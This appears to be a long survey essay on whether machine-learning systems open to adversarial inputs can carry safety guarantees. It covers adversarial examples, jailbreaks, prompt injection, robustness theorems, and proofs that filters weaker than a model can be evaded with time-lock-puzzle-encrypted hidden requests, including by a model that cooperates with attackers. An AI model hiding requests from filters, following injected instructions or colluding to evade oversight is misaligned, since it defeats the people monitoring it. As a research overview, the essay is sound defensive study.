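# Can machine-learning systems that remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs carry safety-critical guarantees?

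## Adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and what a safety guarantee claims

Engineers usually judge a machine-learning system by how often it gives the right answer on new data of the kind it will meet in use. A system can do very well on that test and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such inputs. The field developed around spam filters and image recognition, and now includes the large language models behind chat assistants. Its findings matter for safety because a guarantee about a system's behavior has to hold for the inputs that other people choose to give it.

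The best-known case comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects, labelled correctly. They changed the pixels by about 0.0065 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The pictures looked unchanged to the eye, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture they showed an ostrich.

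Attacks on language models work through the wording of the prompt. For example, a developer trains a chat assistant to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and it refuses when a user asks outright. But when the user puts the same question in a role-play, the assistant answers it.

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and found that many of these altered inputs also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues found the same weakness while working on computer security, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented at a conference in 2013. They calculated which small changes to a malicious PDF file most reduced a detector's suspicion score, made them step by step, and easily evaded the detector. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces research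 on evading spam filters back to 2004. Those earlier methods worked only on simple classifiers, while the 2013 methods worked on neural networks. Researchers still disagree about why such inputs exist.

### Defining the attacks

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input that it labels correctly. An adversarial example for $x$ is another input $x'$ such that

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

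The bars measure the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. For images, researchers most often use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, with a limit such as 8/255. The inputs within the limit make up the perturbation set, and the classifier is robust at $x$ if the set contains no adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses essentially this definition.

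The limit has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same across the whole set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer over a smaller one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel's brightness by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly.

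Assuming small distances is convenient, but attackers have no reason to stay within them. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, observe that malware need not resemble any harmless program, as long as the detector fails to flag it. Biggio and colleagues likewise held that the right distance depends on the application. A spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its point, while the author of a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any.

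A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to a long run of questions and could not check them, so a jailbreak that produced only one answer would be of little use. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a rough counterpart for image classifiers, a single faint pattern that will probably change the label of almost any natural photograph it is added to. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that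 the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes.

None of the three has an agreed distance or perturbation set. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why jailbreaks lack one. With images, whether an answer is wrong depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog rightly changes the label, so the definition has to limit the attacker to images close to a particular original. A jailbreak has no such starting point, because the developer wants the harmful answer never to appear, whatever the prompt, so any string of text is a candidate attack. Prompt injection is equally open-ended, since instructions can sit anywhere in the material a model reads and can take effect over several steps.

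Success is also harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the image is misclassified, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that some of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is useless, and that the judges are themselves open to attack. Success is somewhat easier to determine for prompt injection, because an experimenter can check whether the model sent a forbidden email, for example.

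Some researchers think preventing jailbreaks might be easier than getting every input right, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues report this view and answer that a harmful request can often be broken into questions that are each innocent, so it is difficult even to specify what the model must never produce. The field could also have studied an artificial version of the problem, such as jailbreaks that consist of a fixed-length prefix, but it has mostly preferred to study attackers as they are. That choice is defensible, but a proof must cover a defined set of inputs, and researchers have not agreed on one for jailbreaks.

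### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, know, query and spend. Biggio and colleagues separated the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a later taxonomy written for the US standards agency NIST, appears from the OECD's summary to make much the same distinctions.

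In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each change to the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times, or cannot query the model at all before the real attempt. Denying access gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original.

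How much the threat model matters is plain from one network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. On unaltered pictures it was right 87.3% of the time. They then allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel:

| Attacker's position | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No weights; works from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
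| No weights; works from a copy that had the same resistant training | 64.2% |
| Has the weights; 7 search steps per picture | 50.0% |
| Has the weights; 20 search steps per picture | 45.8% |

A developer who reported only the top row would make the network look nearly invulnerable. The bottom two rows differ only in computing effort, and a better search could lower the figure further.

The attacks that researchers permit against language models have grown stronger. Rando and colleagues note that researchers now often let the attacker retrain the model to see whether its refusals survive. This would be pointless for an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. But someone seeking forbidden information from a language model does not mind damaging the rest of the model as long as they get the information.

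### Right on average, wrong in the worst case

Average accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right whatever the attacker does within the threat model. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a classifier has to tell class +1 from class −1 using 10,000 independent measurements. Each measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. The sign of a single measurement indicates the right class only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its centre is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

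Now suppose an attacker moves every measurement by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The natural spread is 1, so nobody looking at a single measurement would notice. But because all 10,000 shifts are in the same direction, they move the average by the full 0.06. It now centres three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the same classifier's accuracy falls from above 99% to 0.13%. With shifts of 0.1, the margin is seven standard deviations and accuracy is practically zero.

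Real classifiers behave in much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues took a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and their attack raised the error to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Alterations about one-sixteenth as large, chosen to cause errors, brought accuracy to 0%. Most directions of change are harmless, so random testing, even with very noisy inputs, is a poor way to find the harmful ones that an attacker looks for.

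### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written $\theta$, to make its average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, changes the objective to

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

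The innermost part of the formula is the most damage that any change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $S$ can do for an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The next part averages that damage over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outermost part chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model on a batch of inputs and adjusting the weights so that the model does better on the attacked versions.

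If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, the formula would amount to a guarantee, because no permitted change could fool the model. Neither condition holds in practice. The attack in the inner step follows the slope of the loss upward and can stop at a peak that is not the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted the climb 100,000 times on individual examples and kept reaching peaks of similar height, which is encouraging, but they acknowledge that an isolated higher peak could still exist. The loss was also not close to zero on CIFAR-10, where more than half of the attacked pictures still fooled the network.

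The inner step is harder for language models. Text changes one word or fragment at a time, so there is no smooth slope to follow, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks by hand than automated searches do. Developers therefore train against attacks they already know about, which keeps the average in the formula but largely drops the maximum.

### Proofs, statistical bounds and tested claims

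People use "guarantee" for at least three kinds of statement, and confusion between them accounts for some of the disagreement about which guarantees these systems can carry.

A proof covers every input in a stated set. A certificate for an image classifier establishes that $f(x') = f(x)$ for all $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of a given $x$, including inputs produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover inputs just outside the set, and it does not show that $f(x)$ was correct.

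A tester who draws 3,000 inputs at random from a system's ordinary traffic and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such traffic is below about one in a thousand. The confidence in this probabilistic bound depends entirely on the random draw. An attacker does not choose inputs at random, so the classifier with 10,000 measurements would have an excellent bound and still fail nearly every time under attack.

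A reasoned safety claim rests on tests and on an argument for why the tests are good enough. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a language model protected by specially trained filters, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is serious evidence about those people, that much time and those ten questions, but extending it to a determined group with a year to work takes a further argument, of the kind a safety case sets out in full.

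The three are easy to confuse. Mądry and colleagues refer to a guarantee against all permitted attacks when they describe their objective, but their evidence for the trained networks comes from the attacks they tried.

In safety-critical uses, rare and worst cases matter most. A system that makes a million decisions a day and is right 99.9% of the time is still wrong a thousand times a day, while some industries aim for closer to one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Unusual cases are common even without an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which a car must obey at a junction but ignore on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. An attacker can deliberately send, every day, an input that would occur by chance once in a billion years, so engineers can infer little about the failure rate under attack from the rate in ordinary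 use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in an introductory brief that machine learning will have to become much more reliable before it can safely take on safety-critical work.

It is unclear whether that will come with scale. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to resist attack than to be accurate, which suggests that larger models at least have the capacity to be robust. Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models are generally harder to attack than their predecessors, but they attribute this to progress on the average case and see hardly any progress on the worst case.

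*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can often reduce the accuracy of a classifier that outperforms humans to the level of random guessing, and it treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance. If the same holds beyond image recognition, a system could surpass every human expert at its task and still lose to an opponent who has studied its mistakes.

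The remaining choice is whether to base deployment on proof or on tested defences. A proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, provided they fall within a set that has been formally specified. Testing can evaluate a whole deployed system, including its language model, but the results hold only until someone finds a better attack.

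## Theorems about the limits of robustness

A system can be proved robust only if it actually is robust, and some researchers have argued mathematically that certain systems cannot be. Each of their theorems assumes something about the data, the model or the attacker, so its practical importance depends on how well those assumptions fit the systems people use.

### How many parameters a smooth model needs

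One way to make a classifier robust is to make it smooth, so that a small change in the input can produce only a small change in the output. Let the output be a number between −1 and +1 whose sign gives the class. The classifier's Lipschitz constant, $L$, is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the output is +1 and $L$ is 1, an attacker must move the input by at least 1 to bring the output down to 0, where the class changes. If $L$ is 10, a distance of 0.1 may be enough.

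Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that smoothness requires a large model. Suppose a model has $p$ parameters and its developers fit it to $n$ examples, each consisting of $d$ numbers. The parameters must stay within reasonable bounds, and the output must change smoothly as they change, which holds for ordinary neural networks of moderate depth. The labels must contain some noise, so that even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of $\sigma^2 > 0$. The inputs must also satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. For every function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

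$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this, as do points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions, and the theorem also covers data that fall into several such clusters.

Now suppose the model's average squared error on its training data is below the noise level, at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$. No predictor can do that well on new data, so the model must have memorised some of the noise. With high probability over the draw of the data, every such model satisfies

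$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

For a dataset of a million examples ($n$) with a thousand numbers each ($d$), $nd$ is a billion. Ignoring constants, a model with 10 million parameters, ten for every example, has a Lipschitz constant of order 10. Bringing it down to order 1 takes about a billion parameters. Fitting the data smoothly takes roughly $d$ times as many parameters as the roughly $n$ needed just to fit it.

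The proof works by counting functions. Suppose a fixed function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. Isoperimetry keeps the function close to its average almost everywhere, so it cannot be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. For at least one of the two values, the probability that a random input produces it is therefore at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Around half of the $n$ examples have that value as their label, so the chance that this function fits all of them is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $L = 1$ in the example above, that is $e^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. A family of models is likely to include a function that fits only if it contains enough different functions to offset this small probability. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably, so $p$ must reach about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges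 to the law. The full proof extends this to real labels, which are not coin flips, by applying the same count to their noisy part.

Size is necessary here but not sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is close to the best possible by constructing a smooth function that reaches it. The function stores all the training examples, which takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, and puts a gentle bump of the right sign around each. It fits the training data perfectly but doesn't generalize, because a new input usually lies outside every bump and gets an output of zero. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a more realistic case, in which Bombari and colleagues (2023) analyzed two simplified kinds of network. One kind stayed fragile however many parameters it had, while the other reached the law's limit once $p$ was about $nd$.

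### What the law predicts for real images

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Each image has 784 pixels, so the law taken literally requires 47 million parameters. But handwritten digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If they behave like data with 15 to 150 dimensions, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. That range is closer to the experimental results than the 60,000 parameters required by the classical rule of one per example.

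For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, the same reasoning suggests that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion. Researchers might therefore have lacked a robust ImageNet model simply because they had not trained a large enough one.

Bubeck and Sellke rightly call this comparison "highly speculative". The law concerns straight-line distance and error on the training data, while the experiments measured the largest change to any pixel and accuracy on new pictures. The effective number of dimensions matters even more. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached. They also warn that such estimates may be too low for their purpose, because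 data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The prediction shifts by a factor of 20 to 200 depending on the estimate, so engineers cannot use it to decide how large a network to build.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the condition on the inputs and assume only that they lie in a bounded region. The factor $d$ then disappears and the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/p}$. For the example with a million inputs, the difference is large:

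| Parameters | Lower bound on $L$, isoperimetric data | Lower bound on $L$, any bounded data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.03 |

So the need for a model $d$ times larger comes from an assumption about how data are spread out, and nobody has shown that photographs or text satisfy it. Wu and colleagues observe that in practice networks with 10 to 100 million parameters can robustly fit ImageNet's training set, which agrees better with their weaker bound.

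They also prove that a model of any size that fits n noisily labeled examples in d dimensions must have a steepness of at least order $n^{1/d}$. If developers pack enough examples into a bounded region, some with different labels will lie close together, and a function that fits both must be steep between them. With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, this bound is about 1.01, which barely constrains the model. In 15 dimensions it is about 2.5, and it grows as developers add data.

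Peter extends the original law in four directions. It holds at the same rate when the inputs are less tightly concentrated than isoperimetry requires, provided the model is not too large for the amount of data. It also holds for clusters that differ in how concentrated they are, with the bound depending on their average concentration instead of the worst, for models that output several numbers at once, and for examples that depend on one another like successive states of a random process. These results remove some reasons to think the law is a mathematical accident. Peter also works out the constants that earlier statements left implicit, and his bound includes a factor of $\epsilon/512$. For the model with 10 million parameters, the constant he can guarantee is below 0.02, compared with the "order 10" of the simplified formula. He did not try to optimise the constants, so the true figure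 may be much higher. So far, though, the law describes how size and smoothness trade off as the numbers grow, and it does not set a threshold for any particular network.

Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can also avoid the law by stopping training before the model starts to fit noise. Compressing a large smooth network into a small one does not help, because the small network must satisfy almost the same bound.

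The law's notion of robustness also differs from the one that matters for safety. The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere, but a function that fits the data can have a tiny average slope, and an attacker needs a steep slope near an input that someone will actually use. The law also concerns fitting training data, while a deployed system has to handle new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between fitting training data and handling new inputs as an open problem.

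*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) bounds a model's error under attack on training data and on new data. Suppose a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ has an average squared error of $R$ on its training data, and an attacker can move each input a distance $\rho$. The error under attack is then at most $(\sqrt{R} + L\rho)^2$ on the training data and at least $\sigma^2$, the variance of the label noise, on new data. With $R = 0.01$, $L\rho = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, these bounds are 0.0225 and 0.04. So a smooth model that has memorised noise will look more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

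Experiments are needed to determine whether larger models do become more robust, because the law explains only why small ones might fail.

### When accuracy costs robustness

In a second kind of theorem, the obstacle lies in the data, so a larger model would not help. The earlier example of 10,000 weak measurements comes from a construction by Tsipras and colleagues that also includes one strong measurement. Suppose the strong measurement is always +1 or −1 and matches the true class 95% of the time. The attacker may again shift every measurement by up to 0.06, which reverses the weak ones but barely affects the strong one.

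A classifier that uses only the strong measurement is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. The classifier that averages the weak ones is more accurate on ordinary data but almost never right under attack. It would be natural to look for a clever combination that keeps the accuracy of one and the robustness of the other. Tsipras and colleagues prove that there is none. If the strong measurement is right with probability $q$ and a classifier's error on ordinary data is $\delta$, then its accuracy under attack is at most

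$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta.$$

With $q = 0.95$, the fraction is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is 99.87% accurate can be right at most about 2.5% of the time.

An attacker can make the weak measurements of a class +1 item look exactly like those of class −1, while its strong measurement usually still reads +1. In ordinary data, this combination appears only in the 5% of class −1 items whose strong measurement is wrong. To be highly accurate, a classifier has to rely on the weak measurements in those cases and answer −1. But the attacker produces the same combination for 95% of class +1 items, and the classifier wrongly answers −1 for those too. Any accuracy it gains on the 5% therefore comes with a loss nineteen times as large under attack.

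The result covers every possible classifier, including one with unlimited data and computing power. The usual reply is that the example excludes the property that makes image recognition possible. In the example, the attacker changes an item of one class to match the other class on 10,000 of its 10,001 measurements, and a person could not do better than the bound either. But nobody can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog within the usual limit $\varepsilon$.

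The trade-off between accuracy and robustness vanishes if any two genuine inputs with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest genuine one is then perfectly accurate, and perfectly robust to changes of at most $\varepsilon$. If an attacker moves a cat picture by at most $\varepsilon$, it stays within $\varepsilon$ of a genuine cat picture and more than $\varepsilon$ from every genuine dog picture, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

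The reply is correct, but it proves only that a good classifier exists. The nearest-neighbour rule needs the complete set of genuine inputs, which nobody has. Learning a robust classifier from a limited sample can be much harder than learning an accurate one. Wu and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues, for data drawn from two overlapping bell curves, in which robust learning needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples, where $d$ is the number of measurements per example. With 10,000 measurements, that is a hundred times as much data. So when training an image classifier against attacks lowers its accuracy, the cause is more likely to be too little data or an imperfect training method than an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. The original theorem applies in full where an attacker can shift many individually weak signals at once, and designers of such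 a system would have to accept the accuracy they can get from the signals they can protect.

### Bringing out a behaviour with a long prompt

Both of these theorems rely on a distance between inputs, which jailbreaks lack. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reason from probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and they assume that these probabilities are a mixture of two components:

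$$P(\text{text}) = \alpha\,P_{-}(\text{text}) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{+}(\text{text}).$$

The component $P_{-}$ behaves badly and has a small weight $\alpha$, while $P_{+}$ behaves well. Safety training makes $\alpha$ smaller. A prompt then acts like evidence about which component the text comes from, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_{-}}{\text{weight of } P_{+}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_{-}(\text{prompt})}{P_{+}(\text{prompt})}.$$

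Suppose the bad component starts with odds of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times more likely under the bad component than under the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by ten, so they are even after six sentences and 1,000 to 1 in favor of the bad component after nine. From then on, the model responds almost exactly as the bad component would.

Wolf and colleagues make this general. They require that the bad component behaves badly on average after any prompt, and that text drawn from it keeps favouring it over the good one, by a factor of at least $e^{\beta}$ per sentence on average. For any small $\epsilon$, a prompt of

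$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences then brings the model's behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's typical level. Because $\alpha$ enters only through its logarithm, safety training yields less protection than one might expect. Reducing the odds from one in a million to one in a trillion is a huge improvement on ordinary prompts, yet it only raises the six sentences to twelve. Other precautions also lengthen the prompt without making it impossible. If the developer samples 1,000 replies and keeps the best-behaved, the attacker needs about three more sentences.

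Their experiments used Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had already trained to behave well. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used that as a stand-in. About three sentences of the copy's text made the original disagreeable, close to what their fitted values predicted. They also found hints that safety training reduces the weight of bad behaviour but makes it easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If the odds of bad behaviour fell to one in a trillion but each sentence multiplied them by 100 instead of ten, six sentences would again be enough. The experiments fit the theory, but they tested traits such as agreeableness, which differ greatly from a request for dangerous technical knowledge.

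The theorem depends on the mixture assumption. Without it, a model can have a non-zero probability of behaving in some way that no prompt can make more likely. Suppose a model's output does not depend on its prompt, and each sentence has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The theorem does not apply to this model because it contains no component that stays bad from one sentence to the next. A run of ten harmful sentences has probability $10^{-60}$, and the probability approaches zero as the run gets longer, which rules out a such a component with any fixed weight $\alpha > 0$.

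Real language models respond strongly to context, and Wolf and colleagues argue that the mixture assumption is natural because the training text comes from sources that behave differently. Any model's probabilities can be divided into two parts, but assuming that the bad part stays bad after every prompt is much more demanding. Safety training could teach a model to refuse when a prompt begins to resemble an attack, and the mathematics does not guarantee that the bad component would survive such training. The repeated success of persuasion and role-play suggests that present training does not achieve this, but that evidence covers only present models.

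If a behaviour is removed altogether, $\alpha$ is zero, and the odds stay at zero whatever the prompt multiplies them by. A developer might try to remove a behaviour by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though the theorem does not address whether a capable model could then work out the missing information from other things it knows. Suppressing a behaviour does not remove it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2024 in which a common training method taught a model to avoid toxic outputs but left the underlying knowledge in place.

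Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, the wording that surrounds it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept, which gives jailbreaks something like a perturbation set. The concept also fixes which answers are possible, so changing the wording can only make some of them more or less likely.

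The first theorem of Su and colleagues concerns models before safety training. If a model imitates its training text well on average, it must also imitate the harmful part reasonably well, unless that part is very small. For example, if the average error is at most 0.01 and harmful prompts make up 5% of the data, the average error on harmful prompts is at most $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. Su and colleagues then argue that jailbreaks remain possible after safety training because the model still assigns some probability to harmful answers. This argument explicitly assumes that safety training does not eliminate those answers, which they support with experiments that recovered harmful replies by changing only how a model's output was sampled. The conclusion is therefore close to the premise, as it is for Wolf and colleagues. They trace the problem to the training objective and propose a modified one.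 It made models more resistant on two standard collections of harmful requests, with no loss on a general test of ability, but these results do not refute their theorem.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

If a model cannot be trusted to refuse harmful requests, a developer can place a filter in front of it. Such filters usually use much less computing power than the model, since otherwise every question would take far more computation to answer. Ball and colleagues prove that this difference in computing power can make the filter fail. Their theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which one person can set quickly but nobody else can solve without a long calculation.

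The standard puzzle starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. The answer is $r^{2^t} \bmod n$. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers do not help. But whoever set the puzzle chose $n$ as the product of two secret primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so $n$ is 33. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead compute $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, find that $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and get the answer as $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes moments, while everyone else has to do all the squarings. Cryptographers believe that no general shortcut exists without the primes, but nobody has proved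 it.

In Ball and colleagues' construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A program that writes harmless prompts makes random choices between words, and the attacker uses these bits to make those choices instead. The resulting prompt reads like a harmless one. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

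If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts there is a model and an attacker that no filter much faster than the model can stop without also blocking the harmless prompts. This rules out a general guarantee that such a filter will make any model safe, regardless of the model's internals. To prove that such a model exists, Ball and colleagues construct one that searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem does not show that any assistant on the market behaves this way or estimate how often a filter will fail in practice.

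They respond to the objection that their constructions are artificial with an example from cryptography. A flaw in programs on the Ethereum network seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a fair reason not to dismiss odd constructions, though one case does not show how often they lead to real attacks.

The theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, because such a filter can solve the puzzle and read the request. Ball and colleagues respond that it would then make more sense to use the filter in place of the model, and that someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Their point is a good one where a single system has to do everything, but a developer might reasonably pay for two equally capable systems if one had a narrower job that was easier to test, such as judging requests without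 answering them.

Even a filter as powerful as the model can fail if the model is working with the attacker. Two further theorems show that no filter can detect the hidden request in a realistic amount of time if the attacker either shares a secret key with the model or uses a public key that the model has published. These results use weaker cryptographic assumptions but require a model that someone has sabotaged or that cooperates with attackers on its own. A developer could also try rewriting every prompt before the model reads it, which might scramble the hidden bits, but Ball and colleagues show that hidden requests can survive any kind of rewriting that a suitable digital watermark would survive.

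A filter that checks the model's answers has more information, and the theorem about such filters needs a stranger assumption. Ball and colleagues define an answer as harmful if it contains a hidden message that has harmful effects and that only the outside world can unlock. Under this definition, a filter fails even if it runs for longer than the model. The result is relevant to plans whose consequences nobody can foresee. It is less relevant to recipes and instructions, where the harm lies in what a reader can understand, because a filter can read the same words as the user.

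### Rewriting prompts to make them safe

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a more limited defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They give every prompt a harm score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. They prove that no wrapper can simultaneously treat similar prompts similarly (continuity), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every prompt safe. The result requires the space of prompts to be connected, so that one can move from a safe prompt to an unsafe one without a jump, and the score to change smoothly along the way.

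Prompts can be pictured as points on a line, with safe ones to the left of zero and unsafe ones to the right. The wrapper leaves safe prompts such as −0.1, −0.01 and −0.001 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0 unchanged, even though 0 is not below the threshold. This result only shows that a prompt exactly on the boundary gets through, and such a prompt may be harmless in practice. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that harm rises faster beyond the boundary than the wrapper can reduce it.

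In their preprint, Bhatt and colleagues report that they checked the full theory, about 360 theorems, with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a proof. This check guards against faulty reasoning but cannot establish that prompts form a connected space, and text does not form one in any obvious way because it consists of separate symbols. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a wrapper that makes everything safe has to send some different prompts to the same result. That is hardly a defect, since replacing every dangerous request with the same harmless sentence does this. Their main theorem does not cover safety training, filters on the model's answers, or filters that block suspicious prompts outright, which together make up most of the defences developers rely on.

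## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

The theorems above describe whole classes of models, but a developer with one finished network can ask whether that network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. It can't test every input individually, because even a small greyscale image of a digit can have more than $10^{200}$ neighbours within the permitted change (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*). It has to prove the result for all of them together.

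### Splitting a network into cases

Exact verification exploits the simplicity of ReLU units, which many networks are built from. A ReLU unit computes $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, so it is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs $z$. Once a verifier sets every unit to on or off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that applies in a region with flat sides. A linear-programming solver can quickly determine whether any point in that region violates the required property. Any such point is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it, and if no region contains one, the property is proved.

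Verification is difficult because of the number of cases. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Most are impossible for any given set of inputs, and a good solver discards them in large groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that verification is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large family of problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently for decades.

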